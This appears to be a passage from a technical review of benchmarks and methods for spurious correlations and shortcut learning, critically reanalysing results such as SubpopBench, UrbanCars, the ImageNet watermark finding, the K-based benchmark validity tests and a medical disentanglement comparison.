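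If a finished ERM model already exists, the compute used to train it no longer needs to be counted. Training a new network with GroupDRO then takes about 1,200 times as much compute as DFR's extra stage. Restricting GroupDRO to DFR's extra budget would be pointless, because it would allow only about 400 image updates, less than a tenth of an epoch. For methods that correct finished models, reporting the extra compute next to the extra accuracy is more informative than forcing the budgets to match. P-ClArC and DFR would both show very little extra compute, and CFKD would show much more because it needs a generative model, a teacher and another training run.

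The number of trained parameters is a poor measure of compute. D2CP, from *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), keeps a ViT-B/16 fixed and trains short sequences of extra inputs called prompts. The paper reports about 94,000 trained parameters, or 0.11% of the backbone, but this count excludes a diffusion model that D2CP trains beforehand to find possible shortcuts. Training the prompts also still requires forward and backward passes through the backbone.

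Zhao, He and colleagues also copy baseline scores from the original papers where they can, "to ensure a fair comparison". On CelebA, D2CP scores 91.8% and JTT 81.1%. The JTT score comes from a ResNet-50 with an ERM baseline of 47.2%, while D2CP's backbone, a ViT-B/16, has an ERM baseline of 67.4%. JTT gained 33.9 points over its baseline and D2CP gained 24.4. Larger gains are easier from a lower start, and the final scores come from different backbones, so neither JTT's larger gain nor D2CP's 10.7-point lead shows which method is better. A fair comparison would require running JTT on the ViT-B/16.

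### Language and multimodal models

Researchers can assign group labels to the data used to adapt a large language model or image-text model, but not to the data used to pretrain it. Pretraining data has no single task label and no fixed list of spurious attributes, so nobody can calculate its correlation strength or rebalance its groups. For example, we know how often negation words accompany contradictions in MultiNLI, but there is no equivalent figure for the books and Wikipedia articles used to pretrain BERT.

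Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining was essential for good worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, while the choice of pretraining text mattered less. In the whitening experiments, the newer DeBERTa-v3 had much higher worst-group accuracy than BERT when only a last layer was trained on each. A comparison therefore needs to use the same pretrained checkpoint for every method and report the checkpoint's score before adaptation, since some of the model's reliance on shortcuts may come from pretraining.

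*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of training a language model after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. DPO uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. KTO needs only a judgement of whether each answer is good or bad. Shuieh and colleagues applied all three to Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data, then tested on data with a broader range of questions and answers.

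The table shows accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three models. It leaves out two instruction-following tasks on which most scores were close to zero.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: correct answers contain a set word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: correct answers are all from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
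| Questions about a passage: answers contain a set word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions about a passage: answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a passage: answers come late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a passage: the answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
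| Instructions: answers use only three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that SFT is stronger on questions about a passage and that DPO and KTO are stronger on arithmetic. That is mostly right about the level of accuracy, but robustness is how little accuracy falls when the pattern becomes more common. SFT loses 11.9 points when answers come late in the passage and 35.7 when every answer is "no answer", which takes it from first place to last. DPO loses at most 3 points in any row. The set words and dates barely affected any method, so those rows are little evidence of which one resists shortcuts best.

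The training conditions also differed. SFT ran for three epochs, and DPO and KTO for one. SFT's learning rate was nearly seven times DPO's and four times KTO's. SFT and DPO may still have used similar amounts of compute. DPO processes two answers per question and also runs a fixed copy of the original model on both, which takes about eight forward-pass equivalents per question, while three epochs of SFT on one answer take nine. But SFT repeated each good answer three times, which could make it more likely to pick up a planted pattern.

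The 162 trained models cover each combination of method, model size, dataset and pattern frequency exactly once, with no repeat runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. The results also omit the Llama models' accuracy before this training, so SFT's low arithmetic scores could mean either that the models learned the planted patterns or that SFT damaged skills they already had. Damage seems more likely, because the SFT models scored only about 54% even when 90% of the data had no planted pattern.

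## What the scores measure, and why benchmarks disagree

Which method ranks first can depend on the score, even when the data, labels, tuning and backbone are the same. The table shows test accuracies for three invented models on Waterbirds. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set, and the gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Worst-group | Mean group | Average | Gap |
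|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 97 | 85 | 84 | 95 | **84** | 90.3 | 95.9 | 11.9 |
| Q | 99 | 96 | 80 | 98 | 80 | **93.3** | 98.4 | 18.4 |
| R | 84 | 83 | 82 | 85 | 82 | 83.5 | 84.2 | **2.2** |

Q has the highest mean group accuracy because its 11-point advantage on landbirds on water outweighs its 4-point deficit on waterbirds on land. R has the smallest gap, even though it is worse than P in every group. A model can shrink its gap by getting worse on the common groups, so the gap means little without the group accuracies.

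*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same split in its SubpopBench results on MultiNLI. GroupDRO has the best worst-group accuracy (76.0%), DFR has the best mean group accuracy (81.2%), and resampling has the smallest gap (4.9 points). Only GroupDRO's lead, at 2.7 points, is convincing, since the other two methods lead by just 0.1 and 0.2 points.

None of these scores counts false alarms separately, as precision does. For blond hair, precision is the share of faces labelled blond that are blond. On CelebA, moving from ERM to GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0% but lowered precision on the worst class (presumably blond) from 76.4% to 61.5%. Yang and colleagues call this tradeoff fundamental, which seems too strong because in their own Waterbirds results DFR beats ERM by 22 points on worst-group accuracy and 17 on precision. CelebA is a harder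 case because only about one face in seven is blond. A model that labels faces blond more readily will find more of the blond men, but it will also mislabel many other people.

### What a score for one shortcut leaves out

Group-based scores cover only the groups someone has defined. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (2021) argued that the group labels in standard image datasets miss some of the spurious correlations, and results with hidden cues in Biased MNIST showed how much that can matter.

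Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), tested this with more realistic images. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset has a car pasted onto a background, with another object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car in 95% of images. The object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) also matches the car in 95%, independently of the background, so both cues conflict with the car in only 0.25% of images. The validation and test sets contain every combination equally often.

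Li and colleagues measure three gaps, each the drop from the training-weighted average accuracy to the accuracy on one group of images. The background gap uses images where only the background conflicts, the object gap uses images where only the object conflicts, and the third gap uses images where both conflict. ERM had an average accuracy of 97.6% and gaps of 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points, so it correctly classified only 28.4% of the images where both cues conflict.

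They then tested 14 existing methods, including four that use shortcut labels: GroupDRO, DFR, SUBG (which discards images until all groups are the same size) and DI (which trains a separate classifier for each value of the shortcut). When these four had labels for only the background, their object gaps were 1.2 to 3.2 times ERM's. When they had labels for only the object, their background gaps were 1.2 to 3.9 times ERM's. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, because reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on another.

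On images where only the object conflicts, GroupDRO with background labels is 17 points less accurate than ERM. A test for the background alone would miss this. If the object kept its 95% match in the test data, such a test would show only that GroupDRO raises accuracy on images with a conflicting background from 80.5% to 89.2%.

It is less clear that the models rely more on the second shortcut. In the images used to measure the object gap, the background still matches the car. An ERM model uses both cues, so the background partly offsets the effect of the misleading object. If a method stops the model from using the background, the object gap can grow even if the object's influence stays the same.

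A better measure would be the drop in accuracy when the object conflicts instead of matching, averaged over matching and conflicting backgrounds. The published gaps are enough to calculate it. For ERM, the drop is 12.9 points with a matching background and 53.9 with a conflicting one, an average of 33. For DI with background labels, the drops are 28.4 and 27.4, an average of 28. DI's object gap is more than twice ERM's, but by this measure the object influences DI slightly less than ERM. The table shows both measures, in points.

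| Method | Object gap, background labelled | Average effect of object | Background gap, object labelled | Average effect of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.3 | 33 | 15.4 | 37 |
| GroupDRO | 26.9 | 40 | 31.4 | 44 |
| DI | 27.0 | 28 | 36.1 | 38 |
| SUBG | 36.4 | 38 | 60.2 | 64 |
| DFR | 13.6 | 32 | 19.1 | 39 |

Only SUBG with object labels shows clear amplification. GroupDRO's increases of about 7 points might be real, but the results have no standard deviations. For DI and DFR, the apparent amplification mostly disappears.

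Whatever the mechanism, DI with background labels scores 67.7% on images where only the object conflicts, compared with 86.5% for ERM, so someone with many such images would be worse off using DI. Worst-group accuracy would also hide this loss. Averaged over the two kinds of car, the worst combination of cues scores 29.3% for ERM and 67.7% for DI, which makes DI look like a pure improvement.

Methods that infer the shortcut from training errors may find only one of the shortcuts. After one epoch, ERM's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. JTT with a first model trained for one epoch reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but raised the object gap to 13.3. With two epochs, the object gap fell to 5.3 and the background gap rose to 23.3. The number of epochs used to train the first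 model therefore determines which shortcut JTT finds, as well as how well it finds it.

Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble (LLE), trains a separate last layer for each way of altering the images, plus a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, the alterations swap backgrounds and objects between classes. On images with two conflicting cues, LLE has a gap of 5.9 points, while DI with labels for both shortcuts has none. But LLE gets 90.8% of those images right and DI gets 89.4%, so the methods rank differently by gap and by accuracy. LLE needs no shortcut labels, but its users must know both shortcuts in advance and be able to edit them.

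*Spawrious*, the benchmark of dogs with misleading backgrounds, addresses another limitation of single-shortcut tests. Some versions pair groups of classes with groups of backgrounds, instead of each class with one background.

### A watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images in the "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. To test whether models use the watermark as a shortcut, the researchers created ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation image.

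An ordinary ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. CLIP models used without further training gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, possibly because their web-scraped training data also contained watermarked cartons.

Evidence that mitigation methods amplify shortcuts is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Restyling the training images to reduce reliance on texture increased the watermark drop only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. The gain on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. EIIL had a larger watermark drop, 33.5 points, but it also lost almost 5 points of ordinary accuracy.

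Some pretraining choices had larger effects. Pretraining a ViT-B/16 on 3.6 billion Instagram images and then fitting only the last layer increased the background gap from 5.4 to 10.4 points but greatly reduced one of the two texture gaps. A single robustness score would not show both changes.

### Do Waterbirds and NICO++ really disagree?

Bell and colleagues compared benchmarks using SubpopBench's published worst-group accuracies. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of objects, animals and plants in six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

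The negative correlation is weak, however. Across the 19 methods in Yang and colleagues' tables, it is −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.57 to +0.33. Without DFR, it becomes +0.18. The data therefore show no clear relationship between the two benchmarks. They give little reason to expect a ranking on one to hold on the other, but they do not show that the rankings are reversed.

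DFR's poor result on NICO++ may have more to do with the number of groups than with shortcuts. Sixty classes in six contexts make 360 groups, and the validation set has 8,726 images, an average of about 24 per group. Balancing that many groups leaves DFR very little data to train its last layer. Yang and colleagues also ran the methods without group labels. In those runs, DFR balanced classes instead of groups and ranked first on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%).

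The NICO++ scores are also coarse. Four methods have a worst-group accuracy of 40.0% with a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that the worst group often has only five or ten test images.

Waterbirds and NICO++ may not test the same ability. Yang and colleagues classify datasets by how the training and test data differ, and they do not list a spurious correlation for NICO++. Part of the difficulty of NICO++ comes from combinations of class and context that are missing from the training data, so a method that reduces reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds will not necessarily do well on it.

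### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark, each with a test:

- ERM failure: ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. The test is the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. The test is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
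- Convergent validity: a benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that measure similar things. The test is how quickly its agreement with other benchmarks falls as they become less similar.

The third test needs a measure of similarity that, unlike mutual information, reflects how easily a model can learn the shortcut and the real task. Bell and colleagues train two copies of a base model, one with ERM and one with reweighting by group. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

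K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, ERM model) ]

X and Y are the images and labels of that group. As written, this is a ratio for the whole group, but the published values are so small that they are probably per-example averages. If so, Waterbirds' K of 1.32 means the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM model does. A K near zero means reweighting makes little difference, and a negative K means it makes predictions for the worst group worse.

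K behaved as intended in most of their checks. It rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds it also rose when they added noise to the birds, which makes the background more useful, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same K as the original.

Replacing reweighting with GroupDRO gave almost the same values of K (a correlation of 0.97), and changing the learning rate or batch size left correlations above 0.9. But every image benchmark used a ResNet-50. Pretraining changes ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds a lot, so K could also differ a lot for another backbone.

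The next table gives their main results. Convergent validity is how much a benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks falls for each unit of difference in K, so higher is better. They built a second benchmark, AvP, as a check. Its task is to tell animals from plants, and the spurious attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a network can hardly detect.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Best method | Worst-group accuracy |
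|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | GroupDRO | 75.6 |
| AvP | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | GroupDRO | 91.8 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT | 78.2 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | ReSample | 80.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA | 71.1 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | GroupDRO | 72.5 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | CBLoss | 75.1 |
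| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR | 87.8 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | ReWeight | 90.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA | 87.0 |

(CRT retrains the last layer on balanced data, ReSample draws examples from rare groups more often, ReWeight is reweighting, LISA trains on blends of pairs of examples, and CBLoss gives rare classes more weight. NICO++ is also in their comparison, with a K of −0.47.)

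Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on image backgrounds, fails all three requirements, and that MultiNLI and AvP fail only the third. Although CelebA scores well, they say nobody should use it for benchmarking because it treats gender as a binary attribute judged by annotators.

### How much weight can these verdicts bear?

The conclusion about ImageNetBG applies only to SubpopBench's version of the dataset, which has no background labels. The methods therefore use the classes as groups, and similar accuracy across classes is little evidence of whether a model relies on backgrounds. Li and colleagues used related test sets in which the background either fits the object's class or is random. ERM's accuracy was 5.2 points lower with random backgrounds.

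The case against MultiNLI is weak. Its K comes from the language model BERT, while most of the others come from a ResNet-50, and Bell and colleagues themselves say that K values from the two models are not comparable. CivilComments is the only other benchmark that uses BERT, and comparing MultiNLI with it would give a single point, which is not enough to fit a slope. Bell and colleagues' broader criticism is more convincing. Williams and colleagues designed MultiNLI to test language understanding, and other researchers later adopted it to study shortcuts.

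AvP passes the first two tests even though it has almost no usable shortcut. Groups can differ in difficulty for reasons other than a shortcut, so passing those tests isn't enough to show that a benchmark measures shortcut reliance.

The evidence for the third test is also limited. Each slope comes from about ten benchmarks, and the two with the highest scores, Waterbirds and Citybirds, use the same construction and group sizes. If their results agree closely, each makes the other more likely to pass.

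There is also some circularity, because K measures how much reweighting helps the worst group, and many of the methods compared are forms of reweighting or resampling. Two benchmarks where reweighting helps a lot will tend to favour those methods, whatever the reason it helps.

CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, has a slightly higher K than Waterbirds, yet Yang and colleagues list class and attribute imbalance for it, and no spurious correlation. Without group labels, GroupDRO balances only the two classes, but it still raised CheXpert's worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%, so most of the difficulty seems to come from one class being rare. K includes this effect because weighting by group frequency also evens out the classes. AvP has the same group sizes as Waterbirds but a low K, so class imbalance does not always produce a high K. However, AvP's task may be too easy for the imbalance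 to matter. Comparing the group-reweighted model with a class-reweighted one, instead of with ERM, would help separate the effect of class imbalance from that of spurious correlation.

### The same benchmark can disagree with itself

On Waterbirds, DFR has the highest worst-group accuracy in the published results that Bell and colleagues analysed, but LISA comes first in their own table. Both sets of results use the same library, with a search over 16 configurations. The top method also differs between the two sets on most of the other benchmarks that can be compared.

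| Benchmark | Best in Yang and colleagues | Best in Bell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | DFR, 91.0 | LISA, 87.0 |
| CelebA | DFR, 90.4 | DFR, 87.8 |
| CivilComments | LISA, 73.7 | GroupDRO, 72.5 |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO, 76.0 | GroupDRO, 75.6 |
| MetaShift | MMD, 85.9 | ReSample, 80.0 |
| ImageNetBG | Mixup, 82.4 | CRT, 78.2 |
| NICO++ | CRT, 43.3 | Focal, 37.8 |

(MMD makes the features of different groups more alike, Mixup trains on blended examples, and Focal gives more weight to hard ones.)

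One known difference is model selection. The published results come from models selected by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to show the best each method could do, while Bell and colleagues select on validation data. Selecting on validation data probably lowers most of their scores, and it may change some winners where the margins are small. MMD, for example, led on MetaShift by only 0.3 points.

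Selection alone does not explain the change on Waterbirds, though. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues selected models on validation data, and DFR scored 90.2% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In Bell and colleagues' results, DFR cannot have scored more than LISA's 87.0%. Neither paper explains this difference of at least 3 points. A sensible next step would be to compare the settings and checkpoint of DFR's first-stage ERM model.

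The change of winner on NICO++ is more worrying. Focal ranks first in one set of results but near the bottom in the other, with 36.7%. If repeating a benchmark can change a method's rank that much, some of the disagreement between different benchmarks must also be noise. A comparison of benchmarks should first measure how well each benchmark's results agree when it is repeated.

### Choosing the benchmark with the closest K

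Bell and colleagues suggest using K to choose a method for a new dataset. Someone would calculate the dataset's K, find the valid benchmark with the closest value and use the method that did best on that benchmark. To test the rule, they treated each benchmark in turn as the new dataset. They also included Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from different regions of the world.

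They compared the rule with two simpler choices: GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and ReSample, which had the best average over the valid ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy for each choice.

| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Method chosen | Closest benchmark's method | GroupDRO | ReSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | CBLoss | **87.4** | 87.2 | 85.4 |
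| CheXpert | Citybirds | ReWeight | 74.0 | 71.8 | **74.2** |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.5 | **89.5** | 88.2 |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | LISA | **71.1** | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | LISA | 72.3 | 75.9 | **80.0** |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | ReSample | **35.6** | 33.3 | **35.6** |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | ReWeight | **86.7** | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | Focal | **59.3** | 58.7 | 58.8 |

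Bell and colleagues count the closest-benchmark rule as successful in five of eight cases. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie, because the rule and the average over valid benchmarks select the same method.

The rule beats GroupDRO on six of the eight datasets, but four of those gains are below two points. The 2.2-point gain on NICO++ may come from a single run with slightly higher worst-group accuracy, since Bell and colleagues average three runs and 35.56% is exactly the average of 33.3%, 33.3% and 40%.

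Averaged over the eight datasets, the rule scores 71.8%, GroupDRO 71.5% and ReSample 72.3%. Always using ReSample would have done slightly better than calculating K. That result depends on MetaShift, where the rule scores 7.7 points below ReSample. Without that dataset, the rule would be ahead by about half a point. The comparison may also favor ReSample, because the average used to select it seems to have included the test datasets.

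The dataset with the closest K can still be quite far away. CelebA's K differs from CheXpert's by 1.04, nearly as much as Waterbirds' differs from that of AvP (1.10), which has almost no shortcut to use. MetaShift's K is 0.62 from Colored MNIST's and 0.65 from NICO++'s, so a tiny change would have led to a different recommendation. The only close matches are among Waterbirds, Citybirds and CheXpert. Even between Waterbirds and its near-copy, Citybirds, the rule chose a method that scored two points below the best one.

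The change of winner on Waterbirds also affects the rule's recommendations. If DFR had stayed ahead of LISA there, the rule would have recommended DFR for Citybirds and Colored MNIST.

K also requires group labels for the new dataset, and it becomes less reliable when those labels contain errors. Someone with good labels could use them to compare a few methods directly on validation data. K would still take less computing, since it requires two trained models instead of a search over 22 methods. But when group labels exist, testing the four methods that Bell and colleagues found most consistent (CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and GroupDRO) seems safer than trusting one winner from another dataset.

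### Benchmarks where shortcuts do no harm

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) later raised the concern behind the ERM failure requirement for a wider set of benchmarks, which test domain generalisation (the ability to work on data from a new source). On many popular benchmarks of this kind, ERM often has the highest accuracy on the new data, and models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on new data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line".

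This pattern is odd for a benchmark meant to penalise shortcuts, because a model that relies on a shortcut should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that spurious correlations in the benchmarks do not change in ways that cause this loss. Suppose a shortcut in a two-class task gives the right answer for 90% of the training images and 70% of the test images. Following it is still much better than guessing on the test images, so a model that uses it may score better on both sets. A test set can reliably penalise the shortcut only if the shortcut is useless or misleading there.

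An accuracy-on-the-line benchmark can therefore make ordinary training look robust. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says that people tend to assume standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to the overall score instead of the dataset. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test data for examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. They report that widely used benchmarks contain coherent subsets of such examples, and that some of these subsets make up over half of the standard test set.

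The two explanations are compatible. A test set can reward a shortcut overall even if many of its images penalise it. But a search through enough examples will find some that reverse the pattern by chance, so the strongest evidence would be a reversal that also appears in models not used in the search.

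## What a shared protocol must fix

Four projects each hold part of a comparison constant. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) provides ten datasets with fixed splits, a metric for each, default models and a public leaderboard. Yang and colleagues (2023) used their library, SubpopBench, to tune 20 methods in the same way on 12 datasets. SpuCo, a Python package from Joshi and colleagues (2023), contains two image datasets and code for standard methods. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) describes SpuCo and uses it to test a new method. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared ten training procedures on one artificial and two medical datasets.

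| Protocol | What it holds equal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| WILDS | Data, splits and metrics, with default models and hyperparameters | The network, since the leaderboard tracks architectures as well as training methods; the strength of the shift |
| SubpopBench | Data, backbone, training steps, search budget and three labelling settings | Correlation strength; shortcuts without labels |
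| SpuCo | Data and the code for standard methods | Supervision, since one results table can mix methods with and without group labels |
| Müller and Berens | Data, correlation strength, network, shortcut labels and test sets | Hyperparameters and epochs, which vary by method; shortcuts without labels |

WILDS covers the widest range of real changes in data, such as new hospitals, cameras and countries. CivilComments is its only dataset that purely tests performance across groups that also appear in training. Koh and colleagues left out candidate datasets whose shift did not appreciably lower accuracy. This is similar to the later requirement that ordinary training should fail on a shortcut benchmark.

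### What SubpopBench found

SubpopBench starts nearly all image models from a pretrained ResNet-50 and all text models from BERT. For each method and dataset, it tries 16 random hyperparameter configurations, picks one and retrains with it on three seeds, for a total of 19 runs. It repeats this under three conditions, with group labels in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, and in neither. Three methods need group labels in the training data, so they are run only under the first condition. This gives about 12,300 runs overall, consistent with the paper's "over 10,000".

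The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the 12 datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training and validation | No group labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.0 | 59.9 |
| ReWeight | **70.8** | 63.6 |
| CRT | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| ReSample | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| DFR | 67.8 | **66.2** |
| JTT | 64.2 | 60.1 |
| LfF | 55.0 | 52.9 |

The models in the first column were also selected on the test set, while those in the second were selected by worst-class accuracy on validation data. ERM ignores group labels in training, so its 2.1-point gain must come from model selection.

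Some methods also change when group labels are unavailable. Without them, LISA and Mixup have identical scores and standard deviations on all 12 datasets, apparently because LISA then reduces to Mixup.

A high average over all the datasets doesn't measure shortcut mitigation alone, because it combines results from different kinds of shift. Balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. It had no effect on datasets where some attributes are rare, and slightly hurt performance where attributes were missing from training.

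Yang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing a checkpoint within a training run. Compared with choosing on the test set, choosing the checkpoint with the best worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 2.4 points. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 10.2 points on average and by 30.9 on CheXpert.

### What the medical benchmark found

Müller and Berens paired each label with one confounder. In Morpho-MNIST, the task is to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder is stroke thickness. In CheXpert, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder is the patient's sex. In OCT, a set of retinal scans, the task is to detect deposits called drusen, and the confounder is an artificial filter that imitates image noise.

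They subsampled the training data until the label and the confounder were each split about evenly but agreed in 95% of images. They then tested every model on the original test data, a balanced set where the two were uncorrelated, and an inverted set where they conflicted in 95% of images.

The network reduces each image to four numbers. In most of the procedures, two of them (z₁) predict the diagnosis and two (z₂) predict the confounder. Six of the ten procedures minimise

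classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures the statistical dependence between the two pairs. The dCor method uses distance correlation, MINE uses an estimate of mutual information from a second network, and MMD uses a kernel-based distance. AdvCl instead trains features from which a second classifier cannot recover the confounder. Rebalancing repeats images from rare combinations.

The table gives AUROC on the inverted test sets, where 50 is chance, with the standard deviation over five folds. The last column gives the total training time for the three datasets.

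| Method | Morpho-MNIST | CheXpert | OCT | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 ± 3 | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 | 12 |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0 | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 | 9 |
| AdvCl | 96 ± 1 | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 | 40 |
| dCor | 92 ± 1 | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 | 31 |
| dCor with rebalancing | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 | 16 |
| MINE | 98 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 | 629 |
| MMD | 91 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 82 ± 3 | 25 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works better than rebalancing alone. The evidence for this comes mainly from OCT, where adding dCor raises the score by 8 points, compared with 1 point on the other two datasets. Even on OCT, rebalancing's standard deviation of 9 points over five folds gives a standard error of about 4, so the gain is suggestive but not conclusive.

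Combining dCor with rebalancing changed the features more than the scores reflect. On Morpho-MNIST, a simple classifier could recover stroke thickness from the two digit features with 84% accuracy after rebalancing alone, but only 52% after the combination.

All ten procedures train on confounder labels, including the ERM baseline, which learns to predict the confounder as a second task. They are therefore in the same supervision tier, but the baseline is not quite ordinary ERM. The selection rule may also have hurt the baseline's performance. Müller and Berens kept the model with the lowest validation loss, and their validation folds presumably have the same 95% correlation as the training data. In SubpopBench, choosing a checkpoint by lowest loss lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 9.8 points.

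### The steps of a protocol

A fuller protocol could combine the controls in these projects with some that they lack. In the last column, "published" means that a source recommends the step or already follows it, and "inferred" means that the step follows from mismatches between published results.

| Step | Unfairness it removes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One data release, with the count of every group | Results under one dataset name come from different data | Fixed splits published; full counts inferred |
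| 2. Several correlation strengths, with the same test sets | A method appears only at a strength that suits it | Varying the strength published; a common set of strengths inferred |
| 3. Rankings within a supervision tier | Extra labels look like a better method | Separate labelling settings published; a full label budget inferred |
| 4. Equal search budgets and a stated selection rule, with results under a second rule | Better tuning looks like a better method | Budgets and stated rules published; reporting a second rule inferred |
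| 5. The same starting model | Better pretraining looks like a better method | Published; repeating the test on a second backbone inferred |
| 6. Scores for every group, with intervals over seeds | A convenient score or a lucky run decides the ranking | Using several metrics published; the intervals inferred |
| 7. A test with an unlabelled shortcut | A method fixes one cue and fails on another | The need published; the design inferred |
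| 8. A common output format for detection, and a track that combines detection with mitigation | Detection methods are scored on incompatible outputs | Inferred |

### Data and correlation strengths

MetaShift shows why the release should include group counts. *Discover and Cure* (2023) uses a version whose training set has 231 cats with sofas, 380 cats with beds, 145 dogs with benches and 367 dogs with bikes. Its test set has 460 cats and dogs with shelves. No background in the training set appears with both animals, so background alone predicts the animal. SubpopBench's version has 2,276 training images, with at least 196 in each of its four groups. The 2026 tests of DINOv2 backbones used a third version.

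The release should also state the units of any correlation measure. Yang and colleagues list a mutual information of 0.37 for Waterbirds and entropies of 0.78 and 0.82 for the label and the background. Because the first figure is in nats (natural logarithms) and the other two are in bits, putting all three into the paper's formula for normalised mutual information gives 0.46 instead of the correct value of 0.67, which the paper reports.

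*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts datasets into three kinds: ordinary datasets that turned out to contain shortcuts, datasets with an added decoy such as a coloured patch, and datasets built around more complex shortcuts. A protocol should probably include all three, because decoys are the easiest to control but least resemble the shortcuts people miss.

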